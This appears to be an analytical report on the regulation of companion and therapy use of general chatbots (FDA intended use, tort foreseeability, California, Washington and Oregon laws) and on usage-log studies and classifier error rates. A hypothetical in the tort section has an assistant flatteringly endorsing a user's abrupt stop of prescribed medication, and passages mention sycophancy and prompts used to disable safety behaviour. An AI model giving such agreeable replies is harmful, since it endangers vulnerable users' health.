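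The regulation allows the FDA to use a provider's knowledge of how consumers use its chatbot as evidence of intended use, and the preamble treats consumers' actual use as relevant to the seller's intent. But that knowledge isn't necessarily enough to make the chatbot a device. The FDA may need several pieces of evidence, though one may be enough in some cases.

The cases that the FDA cites also differ from that of a general chatbot. The glove maker's only customers used its product medically. The provider of an assistant that people mostly use for emails and homework would probably sell much the same product if nobody sought therapy from it. Its knowledge of therapy use is therefore weaker evidence of why it sells the product. That evidence becomes stronger if the provider then adds features for therapy use, such as a symptom tracker and a course of exercises for panic attacks.

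The rule also has an awkward effect on research because it refers to what a firm knows. A provider that studies its conversations for signs of therapy use creates evidence of that knowledge, which a provider with no such study would lack. Tort law, as explained below, gives much less protection to a company that chose not to investigate.

### The argument over ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. It lets users upload health records, and it offers to explain medical concepts and test results and to help users prepare for appointments and explore wellness strategies. OpenAI states that it is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

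The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, by the student fellow Quincy Martin and the Harvard law student Alex Peile, argues that this disclaimer fails. They note that the FDA can look beyond promotional claims. OpenAI has acknowledged that people routinely ask its original chatbot about health, and some will predictably use the new product to avoid the time and cost of seeing a doctor about a cough or a blemish. If OpenAI doesn't build in guardrails against this, they regard the omission as an intentional feature of the design. They conclude that the intended use includes diagnosis, and that one diagnostic function puts the product under the FDA's authority even if its other functions concern healthy living.

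Martin and Peile are right that a disclaimer can't settle the question, but their argument about guardrails is weaker. The FDA's own examples of design evidence mostly involve features that suit an undisclosed purpose, such as a stent sized for a use other than the stated one. A missing restriction is much more ambiguous evidence. A search engine also lets people look up their symptoms, and few would call it a medical device for that reason. The better design argument is that ChatGPT Health takes in a person's own records and tailors its answers to them. They mention this when contrasting the product with older websites such as WebMD, but mainly to show that it is risky.

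OpenAI could also argue that its disclaimer matches what it offers. Explaining a medical term or drafting questions for a doctor is not diagnosis, whereas the sellers in many of the FDA's cases used labels that were plainly false. Martin and Peile assume that people will use the product for diagnosis, but give no figures on how often. They also argue that the FDA should be obliged to act. The Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), a case about the FDA, that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

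The FDA's guidance on wellness products also helps OpenAI, but only in part. *General Wellness* (2026), issued in January, sets out the agency's compliance policy for low-risk products that promote a healthy lifestyle. Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026) lists claims to promote relaxation or manage stress among the guidance's examples. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) explains that a product must still have only a general wellness use and pose a low risk, but that the FDA now interprets these two requirements more flexibly. The policy now expressly includes some wearables that estimate measures such as blood pressure, if the results are only for wellness and do not replace an authorised device.

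ChatGPT Health's advice on sleep or exercise could fit within this policy, but an explanation of an abnormal blood test is much harder to describe as general wellness. According to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, even lower-risk software can trigger FDA oversight if its labelling, claims or functionality refer to disease or suggest clinical decision-making. The law firm Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* likewise finds that the updates add some flexibility but do not overhaul the policies.

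On this evidence, the FDA could make a reasonable case that ChatGPT Health's functions for interpreting health records are medical devices, but the claim that ChatGPT Health as a whole is already "legally" a device goes too far. The case is weaker for ordinary ChatGPT because a general assistant has no features built around medical records. The wellness policy is most useful to a companion or stress-relief app that avoids mentioning disorders, although a regulator could still dispute that such an app is low-risk if many of its users are in crisis.

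### What the FDA has considered so far

The FDA has had opportunities to say how this law applies to general chatbots. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair, Ami Bhatt, opened by explaining that the meeting would focus on devices intended to diagnose, treat or prevent mental health conditions, not on broadly available generative AI tools. By then the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none of which used generative AI for mental health.

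The committee instead discussed a hypothetical therapy chatbot that a doctor prescribes to an adult with major depression. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records members' concern that such a product's function could shift away from its intended use after release. Because that product already has a defined medical purpose, the concern does not address when a product without one acquires one.

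Several speakers raised general chatbots anyway. Researchers William Agnew and Desmond Ong described widespread, unregulated use of general-purpose models for mental health support. Sneha Dave of Generation Patient urged the FDA to regulate AI companions as medical devices. Thomas Hull, a psychologist speaking about the wellness app Ash, disagreed, arguing that existing policy deals with the main risks of low-risk wellness tools. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, objected that vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis, so wellness and mental health products overlap. Her objection is especially relevant to general assistants, because people with mild problems and people in crisis use the same chat window. The committee left these products off its agenda, but it did not rule that they fall outside device law.

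In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the paper lists uncertainty about the limits of a device's intended use among the risks. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes one way this uncertainty can arise. A chatbot may begin with general information and become more directive as the conversation continues. A user might ask what a panic attack is and, twenty messages later, receive instructions for treating one, which a label describing only the opening exchange would not cover.

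*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) also covers products built on other companies' models. Under the approach it describes, the FDA would evaluate the final product that reaches users according to that product's intended use. A therapy app would therefore have to satisfy the FDA for its own intended use, even if the underlying model had none.

FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no policy change and does not address whether the FDA already has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. Neither a company nor a claimant can cite the paper as a rule on whether the company may leave therapy use alone.

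### Foreseeability in negligence and product liability

Tort law, which governs when someone must compensate another person for harm, doesn't require anyone to determine what a company wanted its product to be. It varies by state, but courts often draw on the Restatements, the American Law Institute's summaries of the law. A Restatement rule binds a court only once that court adopts it.

Section 395 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, on careless manufacture, protects people who use a product for a purpose the manufacturer should expect. A comment on the section gives the example of a chair, which is made for sitting on, though its maker can reasonably expect someone to stand on it. Section 402A, on strict liability, covers defective products that are unreasonably dangerous. Under its comments, a seller is not liable for harm from abnormal handling, but may have to warn of a danger it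 has reason to anticipate from a particular use.

Under the later *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks, and its warnings are inadequate if reasonable ones would have done so. In either case, the omission must also have made the product not reasonably safe. Both rules cover only uses that a seller can reasonably be expected to foresee, and sellers need not guard against every conceivable form of abuse. One illustration again uses a chair, which tips over when a student climbs to the top bar of its back to reach a bookshelf. The maker need not design against such unreasonable misuse.

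Some states use a different test for design defects. Under the California Supreme Court's decision in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant can prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used "in an intended or reasonably foreseeable manner". Because the test treats intended and foreseeable uses alike, a company gains little by showing that it did not intend a foreseeable use.

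Negligence is a separate claim about how the company behaved. Under the Third Restatement's volume on physical and emotional harm, courts weigh the foreseeable likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of precautions, and a company can be careless for failing to allow for other people's predictable misconduct. A claimant who can't persuade a court that a chatbot is a "product" may still be able to sue for negligence. Whether a chatbot is a product remains disputed because the Restatement's main definition covers tangible property but can include other things that people distribute and use in a similar way.

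### One case under the tort rules

Suppose a company sells a general assistant for writing, study and everyday questions. A man with panic disorder can't afford a therapist, so he talks to the assistant every night for two months. One night he writes that he feels much better and will stop taking his prescribed sedative at once. The assistant congratulates him on taking back control. He stops, has a withdrawal seizure and breaks his arm in the fall.

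The outcome may depend on how broadly a court describes the use. The company will say that nobody could expect a man to manage drug withdrawal with a study aid. The claimant will say that he asked an all-purpose assistant for health advice, as many people do. The claimant has the better argument, because courts generally ask whether the kind of use and harm was foreseeable, not whether the exact sequence of events was. OpenAI's acknowledgement that people routinely ask ChatGPT about health would help him even against a competitor, because the competitor could have read it.

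The claimant must also show that the risk was foreseeable. At the FDA meeting in November 2025, the military psychiatrist Anthony Becker warned that models can agree with users at the expense of accuracy. If the seizure happened after that warning, the company would struggle to argue that nobody could have expected such a reply. If it happened in 2023, the claimant would need earlier evidence.

For a design claim, he could propose a version of the assistant that recognises a plan to stop medication and urges the user to speak to the prescriber first. The company might respond that this would interrupt many harmless conversations. Tests comparing the two versions would help a court weigh this objection. A "not medical advice" notice might not be enough, because under the Third Restatement a reasonable safer design takes priority over a warning that leaves a significant risk.

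If the company's terms banned medical use, that wouldn't make the use unforeseeable, but it could reduce the man's damages, because most states lower an award in proportion to the claimant's own fault. He would also have to prove that the reply caused his injury, which would be difficult if he had already thrown the pills away.

The result could differ if he had spent the evening pasting in elaborate prompts to disable the assistant's safety behaviour, which is closer to climbing the back of the chair. But if instructions for doing this were popular online and worked on the first attempt, a careful provider might well have expected people to try them.

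The Third Restatement also recognises a duty to warn users after sale if a reasonable seller would do so. This depends on what the seller knows or should know about the risk, whether it can identify and reach users, and how serious the risk is. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can usually reach all its active users within a day.

The claim would be much harder to win if the man had become dependent on the assistant but suffered no physical injury. American courts restrict recovery for emotional harm caused by negligence alone. A claim can therefore fail even when companionship was an entirely foreseeable use.

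### What a companion chatbot can do

States have begun to regulate companion chatbots without relying on intention or foreseeability. California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), known as SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with "a natural language interface" that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by "exhibiting anthropomorphic features and ...".

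The words "capable" and "able" make this a test of what the system can do. The definition does not mention the maker's purpose, its advertising or how many people use the system for companionship. *The Rest of the West*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, concludes that the law could cover general-purpose chatbots even if companionship is not their main function. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims agrees that a chatbot's purpose does not determine whether it is covered, unless an exemption applies.

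An assistant that remembers a user's divorce and asks sensible follow-up questions a month later seems to meet the statute's definition of a "companion chatbot" as written, and a tester could show this in an afternoon. A provider might object that the law should not cover an assistant that happens to be friendly. The statute also sets no threshold for how well a system must meet someone's social needs, so a court could require more than politeness.

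The exclusions are of little help to a general assistant. The first covers bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service, technical assistance, internal research, or productivity and analysis related to source information, and an assistant for everyday questions does more than that. The second covers video game bots that stay on the topic of the game and cannot discuss subjects such as mental health. The third covers stand-alone voice devices that neither sustain a relationship nor produce output likely to elicit emotional responses.

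The word "only" could make usage evidence relevant after all. If a company claims that its homework tutor is only a productivity tool, logs of pupils confiding in it every evening would weaken the claim. The statute doesn't make clear whether a court should look at how a company deploys its bot or at what users do with it.

The duties fall on the operators that make a companion chatbot platform available to users in California. The operator of a homework app built on an OpenAI model would normally be the start-up that runs the app. Operators must have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, including a referral to crisis services when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. They must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. From July 2027, they must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. A person injured by a violation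 can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

Washington and Oregon passed similar laws in 2026, both effective on 1 January 2027. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) compares their definitions with California's. Like California's, the definition in Washington's HB 2225 depends on a bot's capability, but it omits the phrase about social needs. Its exclusion for business and productivity bots is narrower than California's because it doesn't cover a bot that sustains a relationship and generates output likely to elicit emotional responses. The Washington law also excludes narrowly tailored educational tools that don't offer open-ended companionship.

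Oregon's SB 1546 covers systems "designed to simulate" a sustained, human-like relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. An assistant that remembers earlier interactions but never asks unprompted questions about emotional topics would probably not be covered. Gluck calls the definition behaviour-based, but the word "designed" also allows arguments about the maker's purpose.

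Other states have followed. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states with companion chatbot laws by the middle of the year, though it names only eleven. Not all of their definitions are like California's; New York's, for example, resembles Oregon's, according to FPF. A provider therefore can't assume that a chatbot outside one state's law is outside the others.

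The table applies the three tests to a general assistant sold for writing, study and everyday questions. The assistant remembers users and responds warmly, but doesn't raise emotional topics unprompted. The provider knows from its logs that some people use it for companionship and others in place of therapy.

| Test | Companionship use | Therapy substitution | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
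| Intended use in device law | Not a medical use unless the provider means to treat a condition | Probably not enough to make the assistant a device, unless its design or promotion also points to treatment | The provider's statements, design choices and knowledge |
| Foreseeability in tort law | Foreseeable, but a claim also needs a defect or carelessness, causation and a recoverable harm | Foreseeable, with the same further requirements | What people do with chatbots and what a careful provider could have learned by the relevant date |
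| Capability in state chatbot law | Probably covered in California and Washington, probably not in Oregon | Same result, because therapy use is not part of the definition | Tests of memory, human-like responses and the ability to sustain a relationship |

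## What usage logs show about companionship and therapy

Usage logs are the most direct evidence of what people do with a chatbot, and providers have published several large studies of them since late 2024. The studies show clearly that people use general assistants for company and for help with their mental health, though such conversations usually make up less than 3% of all use. That share is less informative than it looks, because each study counted something different and left out different people.

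### From private conversations to a percentage

A provider can't reasonably ask its staff to read a million private conversations, so it has a language model sort them. The best-known study of this kind is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues from OpenAI, Duke and Harvard.

The researchers began with a random sample from the Free, Plus and Pro plans, covering May 2024 to June 2025. Published accounts of its size differ. HBS AI Institute gives about 1.1 million conversations and OpenAI gives 1.5 million, while *What ChatGPT Users Want* reports 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations. The sampling method matters more than the size. According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, the researchers drew conversations at random and then picked a random message from each, so a two-line exchange had the same chance of selection as a conversation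 of 500 messages.

This could lead the study to undercount companionship. David Deming, one of its authors, notes in *ChatGPT really does offer mundane* that many people keep a single never-ending conversation with ChatGPT. Someone who returns to the same thread every night would have one chance of being selected, while someone who opens a new chat for every recipe would have dozens. People who use ChatGPT for company seem likely to keep long threads, in which case their messages are underrepresented.

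The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT* reports that the team also excluded business and education plans, traffic from other companies' apps, logged-out users, under-18s, deleted or banned accounts, and anyone who had opted out of having their messages used for training. There are good privacy reasons for some of these exclusions, but teenagers are among the users regulators worry about most, and people who confide in a chatbot may be more likely than others to opt out.

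OpenAI's software next stripped the messages of identifying details and separated them from the accounts. A language model, following written instructions, then assigned each message to exactly one of 24 topics. It could use up to ten earlier messages as context, enough to interpret "what should I do about him?" but not to recognise a relationship that has lasted for months.

The team checked the classifier by comparing its labels with human ones on conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that users had agreed to share. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* objects that the check covered only 149 conversations and that the human raters often disagreed. If personal topics were as common in WildChat as in ChatGPT, a sample of that size would contain about three conversations on relationships or personal reflection. There may have been fewer, since WildChat attracts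 technically minded users. The check therefore provides almost no evidence of how well the classifier recognises emotional talk.

*How People Use ChatGPT* reports only totals, and no researcher read users' messages. It reports no employment data for groups of fewer than 100 users. OpenAI's later releases also add a small amount of random noise to the published figures so that nobody can use them to tell whether a particular person was in the data. These protections are sensible, but they prevent outsiders from applying a better definition of companionship to the same messages.

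### Finding uses that nobody listed

Another weakness of a fixed list of topics is that someone has to think of a use before the classifier can count it. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool Anthropic built that draws its topics from the conversations themselves.

Clio first has a model summarise each conversation without private details. It turns each summary into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and groups conversations whose numbers are similar. A model then reads a sample from each group, writes a title and short description for it, and sorts the groups into a hierarchy that an analyst can browse. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or accounts, and another model removes groups whose descriptions still contain private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) shows that private information can still leak despite these protections.

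To test the method, Anthropic generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio identified the right categories 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy is probably somewhat lower on real conversations, which are messier. In a million real Claude conversations, Clio found uses that few people would have listed in advance, such as interpreting dreams and having Claude run a tabletop role-playing game.

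Clustering is especially useful for foreseeability because it can show a provider that people treat its assistant as a friend before anyone at the company has thought to create a category for that use. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations with Clio costs $48.81, so a large provider can't plausibly claim that it couldn't afford the analysis.

Clusters are much worse for counting uses, because two of them may describe the same behaviour and a broad title can hide an important subgroup. Clio's minimum cluster size also removes rare uses from the results, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

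That limit applies to what Anthropic publishes, but for safety investigations Anthropic switches off the minimum size and lets a few authorised staff trace results back to accounts. One investigation found many accounts using the same elaborate prompt to draw Claude into explicit sexual roleplay, and Anthropic banned the accounts. A company may therefore know about a use that never appears in its public reports.

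### ChatGPT and the 1.9% figure

Chatterji and colleagues assigned 1.9% of the sampled messages to "relationships and personal reflection" and 0.4% to games and role-play. A *Harvard Business Review* article had named therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI, based on posts in online forums. Deming writes that this is "not true at all in our data."

He is right that these are far from the top use of ChatGPT. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* also lists the idea that AI is becoming our therapist and companion among the myths the study disproves. A low share of messages doesn't disprove that idea, because a use can be a tiny share of a product's traffic and still involve more people than many dedicated services have as customers. ChatGPT users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, and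 1.9% of that would be roughly 340 million.

OpenAI has since turned the study into a regular release called Signals. *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, covers messages up to September 2026. Signals samples messages evenly instead of starting from conversations, so long threads get more weight. OpenAI says this makes some shares differ from those in the original paper. An apparent rise in personal talk between the 2025 paper and a Signals release could therefore come from the new sampling alone. OpenAI has also begun using finer categories for some purposes. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) sorts messages into 53 categories to measure how many kinds of task people try.

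### Emotional conversations with Claude

Anthropic's 2025 study had a narrower focus than the ChatGPT study, and its categories fit companionship and therapy better. It drew on roughly 4.5 million conversations from 6 to 18 April 2025. The company first removed conversations whose main purpose was to produce content, such as an advertisement for a coaching business. Claude then labelled the rest, and could give a conversation several labels.

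Anthropic classed 2.9% of conversations as affective, meaning that the user had a personal exchange with Claude for an emotional or psychological reason. The sample contained about 130,000 such conversations from a period of under two weeks. They included interpersonal advice, coaching and counselling, and many were neither companionship nor therapy. *Claude for Affective Use* reports that companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of conversations, and romantic and sexual roleplay less than 0.1%.

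The company also tested whether its categories missed anything. It separately asked Claude whether each of 116,015 conversations was emotionally significant to the user, and 86% of those Claude judged significant already had an affective label. Anthropic used Clio to examine the rest, which often involved requests for medical information, dream interpretation or the analysis of poems. The company had deliberately excluded these as requests for information. That seems reasonable for dreams and poems, but some people who ask for medical information about their depression are looking for treatment.

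For human checks, Anthropic used conversations that users had sent to the company, for example with feedback or a bug report. These users may differ from those who would never want an employee to see what they wrote, but this is a better check than one on WildChat because these were real conversations with Claude.

Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) called the study Anthropic's first formal acknowledgement of this use. Anthropic therefore had notice of the use by June 2025 at the latest.

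Anthropic's 2026 study of personal guidance found a higher figure. University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice. Is that prudent?* reports that about 6% of one million conversations asked for personal advice. The new category includes questions about careers and personal finance, which made up 26% and 11% of the advice conversations, so the higher figure doesn't show that emotional use doubled in a year. Relationships made up 12%, or about 0.7% of all conversations. Health and wellness was the largest subject at 27%, but the summary doesn't separate mental health from diet or back pain.

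### A small group of heavy users

An average can hide a small group of people whose use is almost entirely emotional. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) looked for such a group in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Their platform analysis used real conversations with ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode from late 2024 onwards, and the project also included a randomised trial.

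The researchers followed "power users", people who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of the voice mode on at least one day, and compared them with randomly chosen voice users. They ran 25 classifiers on over 3 million conversations. Five checked for broad themes such as loneliness or possible dependence. If one of these detected its theme, narrower classifiers checked for specific signs, including affectionate language from the user and pet names from ChatGPT.

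Power users triggered every classifier more often than the comparison group, but they also varied widely among themselves. Among about 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English, most triggered most classifiers rarely (for example, in fewer than 1% of their conversations) or never. Only the top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. Over time, most users' rates stayed level or fell, while a small group's rose.

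Phang and colleagues also linked the logs to survey answers for about 400 users. Those who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often. This is some evidence that the classifiers detect what they are meant to, although the group was small and had volunteered for the survey.

Anthropic's study is compatible with these findings, although it reports that a small number of power users did not drive its results and that no category in its sample averaged more than 1.15 conversations per user. A random sample of conversations over 13 days will seldom include the same person many times, even if that person talks to Claude every night. Anthropic says the result doesn't mean power users don't exist. A provider that wants to know whether use is concentrated has to follow accounts over time, as Phang and colleagues did.

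OpenAI could have done this much earlier. The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that the company had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before this project. By autumn 2024, ChatGPT had been available for almost two years and OpenAI had already published its testers' remarks about bonding with GPT-4o.

### Crisis and emotional reliance

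OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that, in a given week, 0.15% of active users show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These groups overlap, so the percentages can't be added together.

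Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that OpenAI had recently put its weekly users at 800 million. On that basis, 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week and 0.07% is about 560,000. These numbers are rough because OpenAI calls the percentages initial estimates that may change materially, and because at such low rates even a good classifier can flag many people by mistake.

OpenAI's 0.15% attachment figure measures a possible harm of companionship, which will normally be rarer than companionship use itself, so it shouldn't be read as the share of people who use ChatGPT for companionship. OpenAI's definition targets signs of an exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of real relationships, well-being or obligations. A widower who chats with ChatGPT every evening and sees his friends at weekends uses it for companionship, but he shouldn't be counted in that figure.

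The figures do establish that OpenAI knew about this harm by 27 October 2025, so after that date the company could no longer treat users' emotional attachment as unforeseen. It also announced that it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models.

| Study | What it counted | Users and period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | Messages about relationships and personal reflection | Adults on ChatGPT's consumer plans, May 2024 to June 2025 | 1.9% of sampled messages |
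| Anthropic, emotional use | Advice, coaching, counselling, companionship and romantic or sexual roleplay | Claude Free and Pro, 6 to 18 April 2025 | 2.9% of conversations; companionship and roleplay under 0.5% |
| Anthropic, personal guidance | Requests for personal advice, including on careers and money | One million Claude conversations, published 2026 | About 6% of conversations |
| Phang and colleagues | Signs of emotional use in voice conversations | About 6,000 heavy voice users, mostly English-speaking, from late 2024 | Rare for most users; over half of conversations for a few |
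| OpenAI | Potentially heightened emotional attachment | ChatGPT users, October 2025 | 0.15% of weekly users; 0.03% of messages |

### What the categories hide

Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT whether the tightness in her chest could be a panic attack, and it suggests a breathing exercise. She then asks for help with an email telling her manager that she needs a week off, and ends by writing that ChatGPT is the only one who knows how bad things are.

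In the ChatGPT study, the label for her conversation would depend on which message the researchers sampled. The first message would probably go under health, fitness, beauty and self-care, which is part of "Practical Guidance", although the classifier might label it a search for specific information. The email would count as writing. Only the last message clearly belongs under relationships and personal reflection. Most of a therapy-like conversation could therefore end up in categories that people don't usually associate with therapy.

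Companionship can be undercounted in a similar way, because much of the ordinary conversation friends have would fall under greetings and chitchat, one of the 24 topics. The relationships category also includes people who want neither a companion nor a therapist, such as someone who asks once whether to text an ex. The true share of either use could therefore be above or below the 1.9%.

Anthropic's method would handle the same conversation better, because Claude would read all of it and could label it as both counselling and companionship. But if the woman had stopped after asking about her chest, Anthropic would probably have treated her question as a request for medical information and left it out.

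A study of donated conversations shows how much the choice of method matters. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, which shares its title with the OpenAI paper, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to export their ChatGPT histories. This produced 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. They sorted the conversations into OpenAI's 24 topics and then, separately, used software to group them by content.

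The second method found themes that the fixed list had split across general categories. Health and wellness was the largest theme in India (8.0% of conversations) and Brazil (9.2%). Self-reflection and emotional support was among the five largest in Brazil. Reflective and companion-like conversations were still a small share, but Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that they were growing slowly in all four countries. The participants came from a crowdsourcing site and two-thirds were men, so these percentages don't describe ChatGPT users in general. People with very intimate histories may also have declined to sell them.

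Researchers can go back and relabel donated conversations, which is a great advantage because they can't do this with the companies' data. In Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, Stanford researcher Anka Reuel complains that "there is no independent source to corroborate it." She co-leads the AI Observatory, which pools real conversations from public sources.

Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* reports that in 2026 Anthropic let outside researchers at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR each study about 250,000 conversations from consumer plans. The researchers chose their own questions but never received transcripts, so they had to trust that the answers from Anthropic's system were correct. Anthropic kept the right to review their work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that might help people break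 its rules, but says they may publish findings it dislikes.

### How far the answer depends on the product

Even within ChatGPT, emotional use differs greatly between voice and text. In a preliminary analysis of 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024, Phang and colleagues found that most of their classifiers for emotional use triggered between three and ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. People who choose to speak to a chatbot may differ from those who type, so voice itself may not be the cause. But a provider deciding whether to add a voice mode to a text assistant should expect more emotional conversations than it finds in its text logs.

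What people use an assistant for also seems to depend on the device. Microsoft's *It's About Time* (2025), a study of 37.5 million conversations with its Copilot assistant, found that health was the leading topic on phones at every hour. On desktops, work and technology dominated during business hours. A provider that examined only desktop use would get a quite different picture of what people want from the assistant.

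Use of products built for characters and stories differs even more from the ChatGPT figures. *State of AI* (2025) reports that role-play made up more than half of the text that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests from many apps to many models, handled for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Some of that is probably storytelling rather than companionship. Zhang and colleagues had to rely on chats that Character.AI users agreed to share, so their results don't measure shares of the site's whole traffic.

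Tamkin and colleagues caution that patterns on Claude may not hold for other systems, and this clearly applies to the share of conversations each use accounts for. A start-up that builds a warm, talkative character on Claude can't use Anthropic's figure of less than 0.5% as a forecast for its own app. Evidence that a use exists carries over much more readily. If people confide in an assistant that wasn't designed for it, the start-up should expect them to confide in a character designed to be warm and talkative.

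### What stays outside the logs

A log shows what someone typed, but often not why. A request for "something kind to hear before bed" could come from a lonely person, a novelist or a bored student testing the chatbot. Clio's developers acknowledge that it can't determine what users intend or follow what they do after the conversation ends. Even a perfect reading of the transcript therefore can't settle whether some conversations are companionship.

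Logs are just as limited in showing whether people use a model in place of therapy. Someone who asks for breathing exercises may be waiting to see a therapist or doing homework that a therapist set, and the two conversations can be identical unless the user mentions their situation.

A model's provider can sometimes see how people use the model through other companies' products, though this is harder than seeing use of its own. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's economic research included a million transcripts of requests that outside developers sent directly to its models in August 2025. Anthropic also runs Clio on some of this traffic for safety investigations, but excludes certain customers, including trusted organisations whose contracts forbid it to retain their data. A provider with this access can't claim to have no view of other companies' apps, even if its published studies of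 emotional use cover only its own chatbot. But it may lack context, and might see a message from a lonely teenager without knowing that the app is meant to teach French.

Developers receive no logs from downloaded models, and OpenRouter's figures cover only requests that passed through its service. People who want a private romantic companion have an obvious reason to run the model on their own computers. To learn about this group, the developer has to use other evidence, such as the forums where users exchange characters and advice on setting them up.

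## Errors and units of counting in usage logs

The 1.9% of ChatGPT messages labelled "relationships and personal reflection" is the share to which a classifier gave that label, not the share of people who are lonely or troubled. If the classifier makes slightly more mistakes than expected, the true share of messages could be about a quarter of that. The share of users who send at least one such message in a month could be a fraction of 1% or well over half. The figure is still useful, but readers need to do some arithmetic to interpret it.

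### False positives when a use is rare

A classifier can miss messages that belong in a category, and it can flag messages that don't. Its sensitivity is the share of messages in the category that it flags. Its specificity is the share of all other messages that it leaves unflagged. The observed share therefore mixes correct flags with mistaken ones:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

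Solving for the true share gives a correction that epidemiologists also use for imperfect medical tests:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The table applies this to an observed share of 1.9%, assuming a sensitivity of 80%. The error rates are illustrative, not measurements of any classifier, including OpenAI's.

| Assumed specificity | True share | Flagged messages that don't belong |
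|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.4% | None |
| 99.5% | 1.8% | 26% |
| 99% | 1.1% | 52% |
| 98.5% | 0.5% | 79% |
| 98.1% | 0% | All |

Even with a specificity of 98.5%, most of the classifier's flags would be wrong. In a sample of 100,000 messages, about 510 would belong in the category, and the classifier would correctly flag 408 of them. It would also wrongly flag 1.5% of the other 99,490, or about 1,492 messages, for a total of about 1,900 flags.

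Sensitivity matters less here. If specificity is 99.5%, raising sensitivity from 60% to 95% lowers the estimate from 2.4% to 1.5%. Lowering specificity by one percentage point has a larger effect, because almost every message in the sample could be wrongly flagged. False positives distort estimates more for rarer categories. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and a classifier that wrongly flagged 7 in every 10,000 unaffected users would produce that figure even if no users were affected.

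False positives also accumulate in long conversations if one flagged message is enough to flag the whole conversation. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of messages and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 5% of ten-message conversations and 39% of 100-message conversations. Phang and colleagues used this kind of rule in their randomised trial, and they acknowledge the bias and adjust for it in a separate analysis. For the real ChatGPT conversations, they had the classifier classify each conversation as a whole.

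Constant errors do less damage to comparisons over time. Suppose specificity stays at 98.5% and the observed share rises from 1.9% to 2.5%. The true share has then risen from 0.5% to about 1.3%, so it has more than doubled while the observed share has grown by only about a third. This correction is valid only if the error rates stay the same. Deming writes in *ChatGPT really does offer mundane* that the original study used GPT-5 to classify messages, whereas OpenAI's notes on its Signals data list gpt-5-mini. A difference between the two sets of results could therefore come from the change in classifier as well as the change in sampling.

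### What the human checks establish

To correct a real figure, a reader needs the classifier's sensitivity and specificity for the category being counted. The agreement figures reported for the main studies cannot replace them.

Thoughtful Technologist reports that human raters in the ChatGPT study agreed with each other on conversation topics with a kappa of 0.46 and on interaction quality with a kappa of 0.13. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 0.46 is moderate and applies to topics overall. If people disagree this often about the right label, any error rate measured against their labels is also uncertain.

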